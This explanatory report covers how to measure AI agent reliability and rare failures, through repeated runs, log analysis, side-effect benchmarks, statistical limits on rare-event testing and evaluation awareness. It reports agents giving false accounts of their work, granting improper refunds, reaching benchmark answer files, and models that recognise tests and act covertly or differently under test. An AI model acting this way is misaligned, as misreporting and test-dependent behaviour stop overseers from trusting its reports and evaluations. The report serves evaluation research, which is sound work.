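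### Limits of the reliability scores

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, which cover few of the jobs that agents do. The 26 airline tasks are a small sample, so each task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. They turned the randomness down, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in products that don't.

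The agents rated their confidence only after finishing, when a customer-service agent would already have paid the refund. A company that wants clerks to step in has to ask for the rating before the agent acts, and the agent might be better or worse at judging itself at that point.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. These metrics don't estimate that probability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an agent, what range of requests it will face, or under what conditions it should work. A company with a narrow use in mind could settle these questions for itself more easily than researchers could for agents in general.

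The paper suggests that its metrics could have given early warning before Replit's agent deleted a database and OpenAI's Operator bought eggs. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight and isn't based on tests of those products.

### Whether better models will make the metrics unnecessary

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do, so developers need to do more than raise accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy would be enough if it reached 100%, because an agent that never fails is also consistent, robust and easy to predict. But they note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

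An agent might not have to be perfect for the objection to succeed. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% would make reliability a non-issue for high-stakes autonomous work. They doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach that level. They acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if their trend continued in a straight line, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

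Their forecast could be wrong, and accuracy has been rising quickly. The objection would then be largely right about outcome consistency, since an agent with 99.9% accuracy can't score below 0.996. It is much weaker for safety. At 99.9%, the company's agent would still fail 20 times a day, and no one could tell from the accuracy figure whether those failures were clumsy emails or deleted accounts.

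### Log analysis

To find out what kinds of failures an agent has, evaluators have to look at what it did. Kirgis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the reliability study, call this log analysis. A run's log includes the agent's instructions, every action it took, every response it received, and the grader's decision. They argue that a score alone can't show whether the agent had the ability being tested, whether it would perform as well in real use, or whether it did something dangerous during the run.

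They recommend starting with a specific question, because the standard of evidence depends on it. Someone looking for cases where an agent deleted a database should miss as few as possible, since people can easily check a handful of false alarms. Someone estimating how much an agent's bad habit lowers the success rate has to avoid both missed cases and false alarms.

The evaluator then checks that the logs are complete. An AI judge can't tell whether an agent broke a rule if the log leaves out the rules. Next, the evaluator writes a precise definition of the behaviour, has an AI model label the logs, and compares its labels with human ones on logs that weren't used to write the definition. Finally, the evaluator compares the runs that passed with those that failed. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it did little to inflate the score.

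Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which better agents failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then examined the logs, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

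Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since half of the tasks were faulty, these figures imply that agents solved a faulty task five times in a row less than 2% of the time. The original score made the agents look about half as dependable as they were.

The logs also showed a weakness that the score did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed for something the policy did not allow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, and 13 tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but such a difference would matter to a company whose customers soon learn to argue.

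Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a properly designed benchmark needs log analysis, because its designers can't foresee every shortcut. The reliability study provides an example. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA set-up, they found that agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers. In many cases, agents had also gone straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark. The researchers then blocked access to both.

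Log analysis can also be expensive, and the AI models that read the logs make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one kind of behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing the task. They also argue that reading a few logs closely often teaches more than running additional tests.

### Checking for side effects

Ordinary software can easily detect some side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program compares this list with the changes the agent made and flags any extra ones, even if the agent achieved the goal. For example, it would flag an agent that was asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage and also posted a comment on an internal ticket about the outage.

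Eleven models each attempted every task once. They achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. The program automatically counted the goal of these tasks as achieved, so a run in which the agent guessed was recorded as a success with an unauthorised change. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. SABench doesn't measure harm, so an unnecessary internal comment counts the same as an email to the wrong person.

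Success rates alone would give a buyer little reason to choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, which achieved the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs respectively. But DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for more destructive side effects in coding. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, they call a run a "harmful success" if the agent completes a harmless request but does damage along the way. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

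To build the benchmark, Chen and colleagues had one AI agent solve an ordinary coding task. A second model then altered the request slightly and wrote a test for a particular kind of damage. They kept the altered task only if the agent both completed it and caused the damage. AI judges then selected the best 150 of the 1,046 resulting candidates.

Newer and stronger agents then completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37.0% without the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of safe success, but it was below 45%. A weaker agent had already made a mistake on every task in the benchmark, so these figures show that many of the same mistakes persist in stronger agents, not that coding agents damage something in most of their work. Each test checks for only one kind of damage, so a run that passes may have caused another kind.

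The company could build a similar check from its own records. When the agent issues a refund, it may change only the payment and the order's status, so a change to any other field or to another customer's account is a violation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends also counting the forbidden actions that an agent attempted but a safeguard blocked. If the company's software stops the agent from deleting an account, no harm results, but the attempt shows what could happen if the safeguard failed.

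### The Singapore–Korea test of data leaks

An agent can also do harm without changing anything, by showing information to the wrong person. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested for this in 12 routine jobs, such as handling refunds, scheduling meetings and moving software code. Nobody tried to trick the agents. Baek, Noh and colleagues report the results for three unnamed models in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every model ten times on each job, for a total of 720 runs.

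The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each job. They made the questions as factual as they could, because "Did any email contain an API key?" is easier to answer consistently than "Did any email contain sensitive information?" An AI judge answered the questions from the full trajectory, including the text of each email the agent sent.

The agents met most of the individual criteria, but a much smaller share of runs met all of them. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the institute and the set of jobs.

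In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the models handled the delivery query correctly every time, but none of their runs met every safety criterion. The third model would have ranked last on correctness alone, but 80% of its runs were both fully correct and fully safe.

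A low success rate can also make an agent look safe, because an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety question as not applicable if the agent never reached the relevant step. For one model in Korea's runs, 19.1% of the safety questions were not applicable. Counting those questions as passes would give the agent a better safety score for failing to do its job.

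The trajectories also showed that an agent's report on its own work can be false. In the refund job, one agent noted that it must not tell the customer about the internal warnings on the customer's account. It then listed the warnings in its message to the customer and later reported that it had not revealed them. Another agent said it had seen confirmation of a flight payment, although none had appeared, and then added two flights to a calendar.

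People reviewed a tenth of the trajectories and agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. This supports the view that an AI model can grade logs well if the questions are specific. In one disagreement, the agent had read only the titles of some software issues, so it never saw the secrets inside them. The judge considered this safe, but the human reviewer thought the agent's safety hadn't been tested.

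Results depended on the test set-up as well as on the agent. On the six jobs Singapore designed, the strongest model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's, although both institutes used the same scenarios and criteria. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated customer started behaving like an assistant, though this seldom seemed to affect the scores. A company comparing two agents should therefore run both in the same set-up rather than rely on scores from different testers.

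### Combining repeated runs with checks on side effects

Repeated runs also help find side effects, since an agent that respects a rule once may break it the next time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) combines the two ideas in a measure of how often every repeated attempt succeeds, leaves the system in the correct state and causes no side effects.

Suppose the company runs each of its 1,000 tasks five times, and its agent succeeds in 97% of the runs. It solves 920 tasks in all five attempts, but in 60 of those tasks it makes at least one unauthorised change. That leaves 860 tasks, or 86%, that the agent completes properly every time. The company can examine the other 140 one by one, starting with those in which the agent touched another customer's account.

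## How much testing would show that serious failures are rare enough?

Running 1,000 tasks five times each gives the company 5,000 chances to see a serious failure, which is still too few to reliably catch the rarest ones. Agent B, from the earlier comparison, deletes the wrong account in 1 request out of 10,000, or about twice a day. Its chance of getting through a test without a wrong deletion is 90% over 1,000 tasks and still about 61% over 5,000 independent runs.

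### The rule of three

If the company sees no deletions in its test, it can't conclude that the rate is zero, but it can work out how high the rate could plausibly be. Let p be the probability that a run ends in a wrongful deletion. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company looks for the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

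(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After n test runs without a serious failure, a company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce n failure-free runs less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

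A clean test of 1,000 tasks therefore supports a deletion rate below 3 in 1,000, which could still mean 60 deletions a day. To support a stricter limit, the company needs 3/p clean runs:

| Limit on wrongful deletions | Rate per request | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 a day | 3 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| One a month | 1 in 600,000 | 1.8 million |
| One a year | 1 in 7.3 million | 22 million |

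The 22 million runs equal three years of customers' requests. The same three-to-one ratio holds for any period, so to show that a failure happens less than once a month, the company has to test three months' worth of requests without seeing it.

Even one failure during testing increases the number of runs needed. The 95% limit is about 4.7/n with one deletion in n runs and about 6.3/n with two. If the company saw one deletion, it would need about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to support a deletion rate below 1 in 10,000.

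An agent that meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 can also fail such a test. If it deletes an account in 1 request out of 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a deletion. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. An agent that deletes an account during the test may therefore still meet the limit, but the company hasn't yet shown that it does.

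### What aircraft software showed in 1993

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined the requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini did not think this excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

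They then asked how much failure-free running would show that software met the requirement. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, they calculated that

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours it has already run without failing. When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first see a billion of them, which would take one copy of the software about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people could model the observer's ignorance differently, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

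By the same formula, after 1,000 test requests without a deletion, the company would have a 50% chance of a deletion in the next 1,000. At 20,000 requests a day, those requests would arrive within 72 minutes.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

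They also checked whether engineers could reach the target by repeatedly fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steeply with each of the first few fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Its average time between failures rose 3.6 times while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining bugs cause failures only rarely.

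Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If such a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days. Flight computers don't qualify because they process ten or more inputs a second, but a customer-service agent comes closer. The company can run thousands of copies at once against a simulated database, and ordinary software can check whether an account has disappeared. If each run costs 10 cents, 30,000 runs cost $3,000 and 22 million cost $2.2 million. Money and the supply of realistic requests then limit testing more than time does.

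### How many miles a self-driving car would need

Self-driving cars can't be copied so cheaply. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

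| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the top row follow from the rule of three. For deaths, dividing 3 by a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles.

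To measure a rate to within 20%, a tester has to see (1.96/0.2)² failures, or about 96. At human drivers' death rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to see that many deaths. If agent B made 1 deletion in 10,000 requests, the company would need about 960,000 runs to measure that rate equally precisely, rather than only set a limit on it.

The figures in the bottom row assume that the cars really are 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting this. Detecting a smaller difference would take much more driving, such as 215 billion miles if the cars had 5% fewer deaths.

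Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. A larger fleet would need less time. According to a message in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would probably be carrying the public already, so the evidence would come from use rather than pre-deployment evaluation.

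Crash rates are easier to test than death rates. A developer can drive 1.6 million miles before release, and Google's cars had already driven about 1.3 million by 2015, although they had been in 11 crashes. Road testing can therefore reveal a high crash rate before release, even though it can't establish a low death rate.

### When a clean test shows less than the formula suggests

The n in 3/n counts independent runs, so near-duplicate tasks make a test with no failures weaker evidence, just as they widen the error bars on a score. If the company's 30,000 tasks were 300 variations on each of 100 complaints, and its agent handled all the variations of a complaint alike, n would be only 100. The upper limit on the deletion rate would then be 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, which would allow up to 600 deletions a day.

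Language models' errors do cluster on particular inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models school mathematics problems built from templates, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. On a problem about coloured balls, 82% of one model's errors came when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. A tester who changed the names thousands of times but never used 2/7 would have missed most of those errors. For the company, 30,000 different requests are therefore much better evidence than 100 requests run 300 times each.

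The test requests also have to resemble those that customers send. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong account only when a customer has two accounts. Such customers send 1% of requests, and the agent makes this mistake in 1% of those, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the staff who write the test never think of customers with two accounts, the test won't reveal the mistake, however large it is. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. An agent may also behave differently in a test than in use.

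The result is also weaker if the checks miss failures. If the company's software notices only half of all wrongful deletions, the limit after n apparently clean runs is 6/n.

The evidence also applies only to the system that the company tested. A new model, a changed prompt or an added tool can introduce failures that the old version didn't have. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bug fix may add a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only another long period of operation without failures can show that it hasn't. If the company updates its agent every month and wants to show each time that the agent deletes less than one account a year, it has to run 22 million tests a month, while serving only about 600,000 customer requests in the same month.

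### Evidence from earlier versions

The company could reduce this burden by partly counting evidence from the previous version. Suppose that version handled 3 million requests without a wrongful deletion, and the company counts each request as a tenth of a test of the new version. That adds the equivalent of 300,000 clean runs to the 30,000 new ones, so the limit falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 110,000. However, most of this improvement comes from the company's decision to count old requests at a tenth, not from testing the new agent.

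Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with prior evidence in general. An engineer who tests software for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours has to believe that figure almost from the start. A good record of past projects adds less than people might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, its expected chance of success in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes.

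OpenAI has measured how much misbehaviour rates change between models. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), its researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways. For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of disallowed extremist content rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. A company relying on the old rate would have underestimated the new one by a factor of nearly 20, although such low rates depend on very few cases.

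Replaying conversations also supplies many realistic test cases without anyone having to write them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

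The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, replaying one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

Looking for unknown kinds of failure takes even more data. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real replies for new types of misbehaviour and found none. They claimed to rule out only new types more common than 1 in 35,000 replies. This limit is weaker than the 1 in 233,000 that the rule of three would give, because they assumed that their search might miss a new behaviour that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown types.

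### Stress cases with weights

A tester can find rare failures faster by testing the dangerous requests more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the calculation. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. Each failure counts in proportion to how common that kind of request is in use compared with the test:

weight = share of requests in use / share of requests in the test

Suppose 1% of the company's customers ask to close an account. The company runs 2,000 tests, half of them closure requests and half ordinary ones. A failure in a closure request has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and a failure in an ordinary request has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If the agent wrongly deletes ten accounts, all in closure requests, the estimated rate is

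10 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. With 2,000 randomly chosen requests, the company would probably have seen no deletions at all.

A single deletion among the ordinary requests would add 1.98/2,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 11 in 10,000. Even if none occurs, the company can't be confident in the lower figure, because 1,000 ordinary requests without a deletion are still consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000. The method reduces the testing needed only if the company has another reason to believe that ordinary requests are safe, for example because its software blocks deletions except in closure requests. It could then test closure requests alone. To show an overall rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need 300 runs without a deletion instead of 30,000. To show less than one deletion a year, it would need 219,000 instead of 22 million.

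Kim and colleagues automated the search for dangerous inputs. Their program starts with random problems, records which names and numbers occur in the failures, and uses those more often in the next round. It then weights the results to estimate the failure rate on random problems. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision, but in another case the reduction was less than fourfold.

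The method also separated models that an ordinary benchmark would have ranked as equal. On one template, two models got more than 99.9% of problems right, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. These problems suit the method unusually well because a few names and numbers describe each one completely, which isn't true of customers' requests. The researchers also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure, so the reported savings come from cases where the program had failures to learn from.

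### Forecasting from the worst cases

All these calculations record each run as a success or a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. A model's reply varies from run to run, so a query that passes once may still fail in one run out of 100. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

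The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. The researchers measure this probability, p, for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Then they fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries. They chose a straight line because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, predicts one for a common type of distribution, the Gumbel. If the scores keep following the line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

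Suppose the worst of 100 customer requests leads to a deletion once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000 attempts. If p is the probability of a deletion per attempt, −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If each further tenfold increase in requests also multiplies −ln p by 0.75, it falls to 5.2 for the worst of 10,000 requests, or about one deletion in 180 attempts. For the worst of 100,000, it falls to 3.9, or about one in 50. The company would learn that its customers will eventually send some quite dangerous requests, even if ordinary tests never produced a deletion.

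Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and mostly measured each query's probability of producing one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

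Over all the sizes tested, this share fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

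The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts also had some success with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, but a model's answers to such questions may not match its actions.

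The largest sets in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, and the researchers had to be able to check them. Real deployments can involve billions of queries, and nobody has verified that the line stays straight at that scale. A line through ten points is also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt or customers find new uses for the agent.

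Sampling also requires many runs. If the company ran each of 1,000 requests 100 times, it would need 100,000 complete trajectories, and it still couldn't measure a deletion probability of 1 in 10,000 for any single request.

### Newer methods for measuring rare failures

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure such small probabilities with fewer samples, and several papers from 2026 do this by altering the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight the answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. If they took 500 samples from the original model instead, they would find a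 harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare a model's word probabilities before and after safety training. They use the difference to push the trained model back in the unsafe direction until failures are common, then extrapolate to its original failure rate. For versions of the open model Qwen3-8B, this method estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled runs and a scan of unlabelled runs that took little compute. Direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

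An altered model may fail in different ways from the original. An unsafe version of the company's agent might delete accounts when customers are angry, while the real agent deletes them when an order number contains a typo. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns about this problem and calls it under-coverage. If the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that matters in the original, the few examples receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. If no examples appear, the estimate will be too low, and the results may not show the error.

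*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by sampling only from the original model. The method pauses the model partway through its answers and gives more of the remaining budget to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. It estimates that likelihood from the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a closed model couldn't use the method without the developer's help.

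*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare behavior from the model's replies alone. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a long reply, and 1 in 10 of those produces a very long one, then 1 prompt in 100 produces a very long reply. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that reached the previous stage instead of starting again from ordinary prompts. On 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it estimated the probability of excessively long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts were artificial strings of words, and the researchers say the results are for comparing models, not for estimating rates in real use.

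The company could apply the same idea to near misses. Suppose its agent opens the wrong account in 1 out of 100 requests, starts a deletion in a tenth of those cases, and confirms it in a tenth of those. The deletion rate is then 1 in 10,000, but no single stage is rarer than 1 in 100. If the company saves the state of its simulated database whenever the agent reaches a new stage, it can restart the agent from there many times and estimate all three probabilities from a few thousand runs. The estimate would leave out any deletion that skips a stage, such as when the agent opens the right account but enters the wrong account number in the deletion tool.

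## Do agents behave in tests as they do in use?

Estimates of rare failures, including those built from near misses, depend on the agent acting in a test as it would with real customers. It may act differently if it can tell that the customer is fake. A test may also leave out something that affects behaviour in use, such as an impatient customer or other agents that share the work.

### How often models recognise a test

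Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who forecast misbehaviour by replaying old conversations, measured how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from ordinary use of ChatGPT. They gave complete transcripts to fresh copies of the model and asked them to classify each one. They also had other copies search the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will check or grade the work.

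| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The copies relied mostly on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

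A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every scheming test when asked, but while working it mentioned being tested in only about 27% of them. Some researchers therefore examine models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on each of six open models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best probe for each model picked out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activity therefore contains information that distinguishes tests from ordinary prompts, but a probe can't show that a model uses it.

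If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test can miss a common failure. Suppose the company's agent skips the identity check in 2% of the requests it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of the test tasks, the company will probably see no skipped checks in 1,000 tasks. In use, even if the agent mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it will skip about 380 checks a day.

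### Rates for newer models

Anthropic now reports a stricter measure in its system cards, which describe a new model's test results. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

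In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of all transcripts, and only in the 57% where it had not acted on a suspicion that it was being tested. If, without that suspicion, it would have misbehaved equally often in the other 43%, the true rate would be about 1.8%. But the rate could be much higher if the most tempting opportunities for harm were also the easiest to recognise as tests.

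Rates of evaluation awareness from different tests are hard to compare. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives results from Neo Research, which put models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, however, found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and found that removing instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. A small change to the prompt could therefore alter a model's score.

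Developers may also be underestimating the problem, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that a Mythos model showed the behaviour without any trace of it in its written reasoning.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in use. To check this, researchers change whether the model believes it is being tested and compare the results. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. Their bias fell in almost every case. Without the note, most of the models had shown little sign of recognising the test, so the original results probably reflected their behaviour in use fairly well.

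*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed the parts of a model's reasoning that referred to a test. The model then acted covertly more often, so the original test had made it look safer than it was.

Other studies found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they thought their answers would count. It cites another in which models' remarks about being tested had little influence on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that a model's ability to detect a test is only weakly linked to whether its behaviour changes, but it examined behaviour changes in depth for only one model. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack on real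 systems, convincing the model that its target might be real made little difference.

Recognizing a test can even make a model look more dangerous. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gave harmful requests to the open model Qwen3-32B and examined its reasoning. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its limits, so no single correction for test recognition can work for both cases.

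Developers also can't solve the problem by suppressing a model's remarks about tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in use. They then suppressed every remark about testing they could detect in the models' reasoning. One model still used type hints 7% more often in tests, and a smaller one 65% more often. Because the models were deliberately trained to do this, the experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests without any detectable remark about them, but not how often this happens.

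Changing a model's internal activity may work better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it acted in a test as it did with users. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a model that seemed to recognise the test.

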